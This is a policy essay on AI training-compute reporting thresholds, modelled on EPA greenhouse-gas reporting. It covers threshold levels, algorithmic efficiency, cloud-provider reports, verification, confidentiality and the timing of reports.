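A compute rule could count the compute already used to train a model that a developer builds on, much as EPA counts carbon dioxide that a site captures and sends elsewhere. A company that added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would then report 1.1 × 10²⁵. The rule would need a minimum for the added compute, or every small company that adjusted a large open model would have to report.

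### Three thresholds compared

EPA compared its candidate thresholds by counting the reporters and emissions each would cover. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP allows a rough version of the same comparison. The list gives compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and those estimates total 1.24 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Developers | Models | Compute covered (FLOP) | Share of the 25 models' compute |
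|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 12 | 25 | 1.24 × 10²⁷ | 100% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 12 | 1.04 × 10²⁷ | 84% |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 2 | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | 49% |

A threshold of 10²⁶ covers only xAI and Anthropic. Lowering it to 3 × 10²⁵ brings in Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and adds about a third of the total compute. Lowering it again to 10²⁵ doubles the number of developers but adds only 16 percent of the total.

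EPA rejected a 10,000-tonne threshold based on similar figures, but that threshold would have added 6,566 reporters, while a compute threshold of 10²⁵ would add six. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate implied about 333 hours of work a year for each company, so the six together would work roughly 2,000 hours a year on reporting, about one full-time job. If companies only have to report, 10²⁵ is therefore the best of the three thresholds. The case for it would be weaker if companies that crossed it also faced audits or limits.

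The estimates have large gaps:

- The 100 percent is too high, because the list leaves out everything below 10²⁵. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ by May 2025, so about 290 were in between. If they averaged 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a guess, coverage at the three thresholds would be 81, 68 and 40 percent.
- Eight models have no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
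- Grok-3 alone accounts for 37 percent of the total. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and if the true figure was 9 × 10²⁵, a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover one developer and 39 percent.
- The list dates from mid-2025. Adding Grok 4 would raise coverage at 10²⁶ from 49 to 64 percent.
- Five of the 12 developers are based outside the United States. A rule that applied only to American companies would cover seven developers and about 90 percent of the listed compute.

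The number of reports will grow if the threshold stays the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that developers will have released 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306), and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). Even 306 models would be far fewer than the thousands of sites that report to EPA.

A government that also wants to limit training compute can set the limit above the reporting threshold, as California did with emissions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, three of which leave a hundredfold gap between the two levels. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would each monitor or license training above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷, while one by Scher sets the two levels at 10²² and 10²⁴.

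### When the same compute buys more

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whether a plant emits it this year or next. The capability that a given amount of compute buys rises as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model in three years with:

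10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

At the fastest rate, it would need less than 5 × 10¹⁹. By comparison, EPA's 2024 update raised the factor for methane by only 12 percent.

The rate of algorithmic progress may be much lower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 2.1 times a year and attributes 88 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute. A small training run would have gained much less from these changes than a large one. Lowering the threshold at the headline rate could therefore bring in many small developers whose models had not become much more capable.

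A regulator could directly measure how the compute needed to reach a given capability changes over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by grouping models by capability and looking for those that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model. Reports would improve this method, since Epoch AI considers even its most confident compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of three. But the regulator would also need data on models below the threshold, because those models would show if it had become too high. The European Commission has the same problem with pollutant emissions below its reporting thresholds. Collecting data from a sample of smaller developers each year would help.

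Regulators could also build improvements in efficiency into the unit. "Effective compute" multiplies the operations a developer used by the efficiency of its methods, much as CO2e multiplies tonnes of gas by a warming factor. But every site uses the same factor for methane, while each developer would have its own efficiency factor and want to keep it secret. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Researchers do not agree on how to measure it, and a developer can't know the figure before training.

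There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Cheaper chips let smaller companies train a 10²⁵ model without making the model more capable. Regulators may also learn that models just above the threshold are harmless.

An automatic formula could move the threshold the wrong way. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the largest training run. If that run is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grew fivefold the next year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶. The list of reporters would stay short, but some models that had to be reported one year would be exempt the next, even though they were just as capable. A regulator could instead review the threshold every year and move it in either direction,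 which is slower but safer. Heim and Koessler would have regulators check every few months.

### Cloud providers as fuel suppliers

Reports from cloud companies could extend the coverage of compute reporting, as reports from fuel suppliers do for the GHGRP. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

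These companies could also show a regulator compute that developers' reports on individual models leave out. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running for a year at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform:

1.74 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is more than 40 times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and experiments probably used much of the rest. Even if leading developers reported all of this, their reports would still leave out compute used by others. Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

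*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews two proposals for reporting by suppliers. Sastry and others propose that chip makers and sellers report transfers of AI chips, and Heim and others propose that cloud companies report how much compute developers use.

The fuel analogy fits cloud companies better than chip sellers. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours a customer has bought, just as a gas company knows how much carbon it has sold. A chip seller is more like a boiler maker, because the sale doesn't determine how much the product is used. An H100 running at 40 percent utilisation for four years performs about 5 × 10²² operations, but the same chip left in a warehouse performs none. Chip sales can therefore show who has the capacity to train a large model, but not who has trained one.

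*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's figure by applying the usual hardware formula to every job and adding up the results. The company would then check the total against the chip-hours it billed. Some cloud companies already do similar work for carbon emissions. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) reviewed 50 cloud providers and found that 15, including Amazon and Google, give individual customers a figure for the emissions from the customer's own use.

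Adding the cloud companies' reports to the developers' would count some compute twice, as with fuel. In this invented example, a developer trains one model on two clouds, A and B, and also uses both clouds for experiments and serving customers. The figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Use | Actual compute | Developer's report on the model | Cloud A's report | Cloud B's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
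| Training on cloud A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Training on cloud B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Experiments on cloud A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Serving customers on cloud B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 9 | 14 |

The three reports add up to 34, or 148 percent of the compute used. Resale would inflate the sum further. For example, SpaceX rents capacity to Google, and if Google then rented it to a customer, both companies could report the same operations.

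Each cloud's total is also misleading on its own. If the threshold were 10²⁶, cloud A's total would be below it and cloud B's above, although each did only about half of the training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that a developer could deliberately split a run between providers, as criminals split bank deposits to avoid automatic reports. It suggests that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, so that unusually fast use stands out even when the total is below the threshold.

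The regulator could use the overlap by requiring the developer to name its providers and state how much of the training each one did. It could then check that the 6 units the developer attributes to cloud A fit within the 9 that cloud A reports. This check would not work for Google, Meta or xAI when they train on their own hardware, because the provider and the developer are the same company. The regulator would then need other evidence, such as chip purchases and electricity use.

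Customers may object that their cloud company is informing on them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considered identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* answers that only a few large companies buy enough compute to matter, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. It says cloud companies can count operations from billing records without looking at a customer's code or data. That answer is persuasive for a high threshold but would be less persuasive if the threshold covered hundreds of customers.

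### Checking the figures

Compute is more like carbon dioxide from a boiler than methane from a leaking well, because the developer controls the equipment and has a record of its use. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, existing rules assume that compute can be measured reliably, and this assumption is unverified. A regulator could test that assumption by asking developers to calculate their compute in both of the usual ways.

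Suppose a developer uses its hardware records to report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 30 percent utilisation, but an estimate from the model's size and training data gives 1.2 × 10²⁵. Utilisation of 40 percent would explain the difference and put the run above a 10²⁵ threshold. The regulator could then ask for the chips' own performance records.

EPA's statistical checks depend on having many similar sites, so they would work poorly with a dozen developers. Outside audits would work better for compute reporting than they would have for EPA, because there would be far fewer companies to audit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that auditors approved by the regulator could help detect false reports, with penalties for negligent or deliberate errors.

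### What to keep secret

Publishing data without revealing secrets is harder with so few companies. If the threshold were 10²⁶ and only two developers reported, publishing their combined total would let each subtract its own figure and learn the other's. EPA rarely has this problem with national totals for an industry, though it can arise in industries with only a few plants.

Publishing emissions seems to have led some factories to cut them, but an AI developer that learned a rival was planning a training run three times as large might enlarge its own.

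Kolt and colleagues would give governments the details of training runs, while other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards. Developers would get this information only if they contributed their own. A compute rule could also make public the number of models above the threshold each year and, once a model is on sale, the name of its developer. Outsiders could then notice a missing report without seeing anyone's plans.

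The law needs to protect the rest explicitly from publication. The number of parameters and the amount of training data are like the "equation inputs" in emissions reporting, many of which EPA gave up collecting because it might have had to publish them.

Test results need separate treatment. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose them could discourage developers from testing rigorously, and they propose legal protection for companies that report. Reporting a count of operations carries little of this risk, so a government could require it before settling the rules on liability.

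### When to report and when to stop

A cement works that emits a million tonnes this year will probably emit a similar amount next year, so a report filed the following March is still useful. A training run may happen only once. Suppose a developer starts a run on 1 February 2027, finishes on 30 April after using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and releases the model in June. Under the GHGRP's usual calendar, the report would be due on 31 March 2028, nine months after the release.

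A better schedule would require a notice 30 days before the run begins, listing the planned compute and the providers, and a final report within 30 days of the run's end. The regulator would hear about this run on 2 January and have the final figure by 30 May. The run would need only about 13,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, so a rule that relied on reports of very large clusters, such as the reports Biden's executive order required, could miss it.

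EPA's slow exit from the programme suits emissions that fluctuate around the threshold, but training compute at leading developers has mostly gone up, so these developers are less likely to cross the threshold repeatedly. The greater risk is that a developer stops training but keeps a powerful model. Such a developer could stop filing notices of new runs after two years without a training run, but should still have to report any sale, theft or transfer of the model's weights.

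More compute also goes into a model after training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it if run with enough compute, though some models stop improving well before that point. It suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of compute when they run.

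That would be easier to apply than a threshold on use, because a developer cannot know in advance how much its model will be used, which depends heavily on its number of customers. A popular model answering simple questions may use more compute than a dangerous one working on a single task.

### A law of its own

An act of Congress would protect compute reporting better than an executive order or an agency rule would. The act should require reporting whether or not a limit or charge is in force, so that no agency can suspend reporting as EPA proposes to do for methane.

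The same law should set the threshold and specify who receives the reports. South Korea's 2025 AI law and its decree set a training-compute threshold and binding duties, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that they created no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only way to report them is through the country's financial regulators.

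### Whether to start with reporting

Heim and Koessler argue that a measure as crude as compute should trigger only light, reversible duties. Compute can identify the few models worth examining, and tests of those models can then determine which safeguards they need. They would allow some precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights from theft, provided the developer could drop them if the model proved safe.

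Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to improve both officials' knowledge and developers' own practices. They point out that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address general-purpose models because regulators had not anticipated them. EPA's use of its HFC reports supports the claim that reporting improves officials' knowledge. The evidence that it improves practices is weaker, because the modest emissions cuts that researchers found followed publication rather than reporting to the regulator.

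Hooker questions whether compute tracks risk and expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly. In response, Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a very crude proxy but say that every better one is harder to measure before training. Their argument is a good reason to use compute as a filter, but it would be a poor defence of a ban.

Others think that visibility alone is too weak. *The Closing Window* warns that if methods keep improving, developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. The emissions record makes that worry more serious, because where limits followed reporting rules, they came four to twelve years later. If methods improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, from 10²⁶ to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that began with reports and took as long as the EU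 did with ships could set a limit that missed the models it was meant to cover.

Some advocates support compute thresholds as a means of control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), subtitled "Building the Pause Button", presents them as a practical way to trigger scrutiny or halt training, and argues that regulators should be able to revise them quickly. Developers who see a reporting rule as preparation for limits can cite such proposals, though the GHGRP shows that limits need not follow.

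The objection about delay is the strongest of these. It should affect how a government starts, but the government should still collect reports, because reporting takes a dozen companies only a few thousand hours a year and a regulator would need the same data to enforce a limit. To avoid a long wait like EPA's, a legislature could set a date for deciding on limits in the same law that creates the reports, and let the regulator act earlier if tests of a reported model reveal a serious danger.
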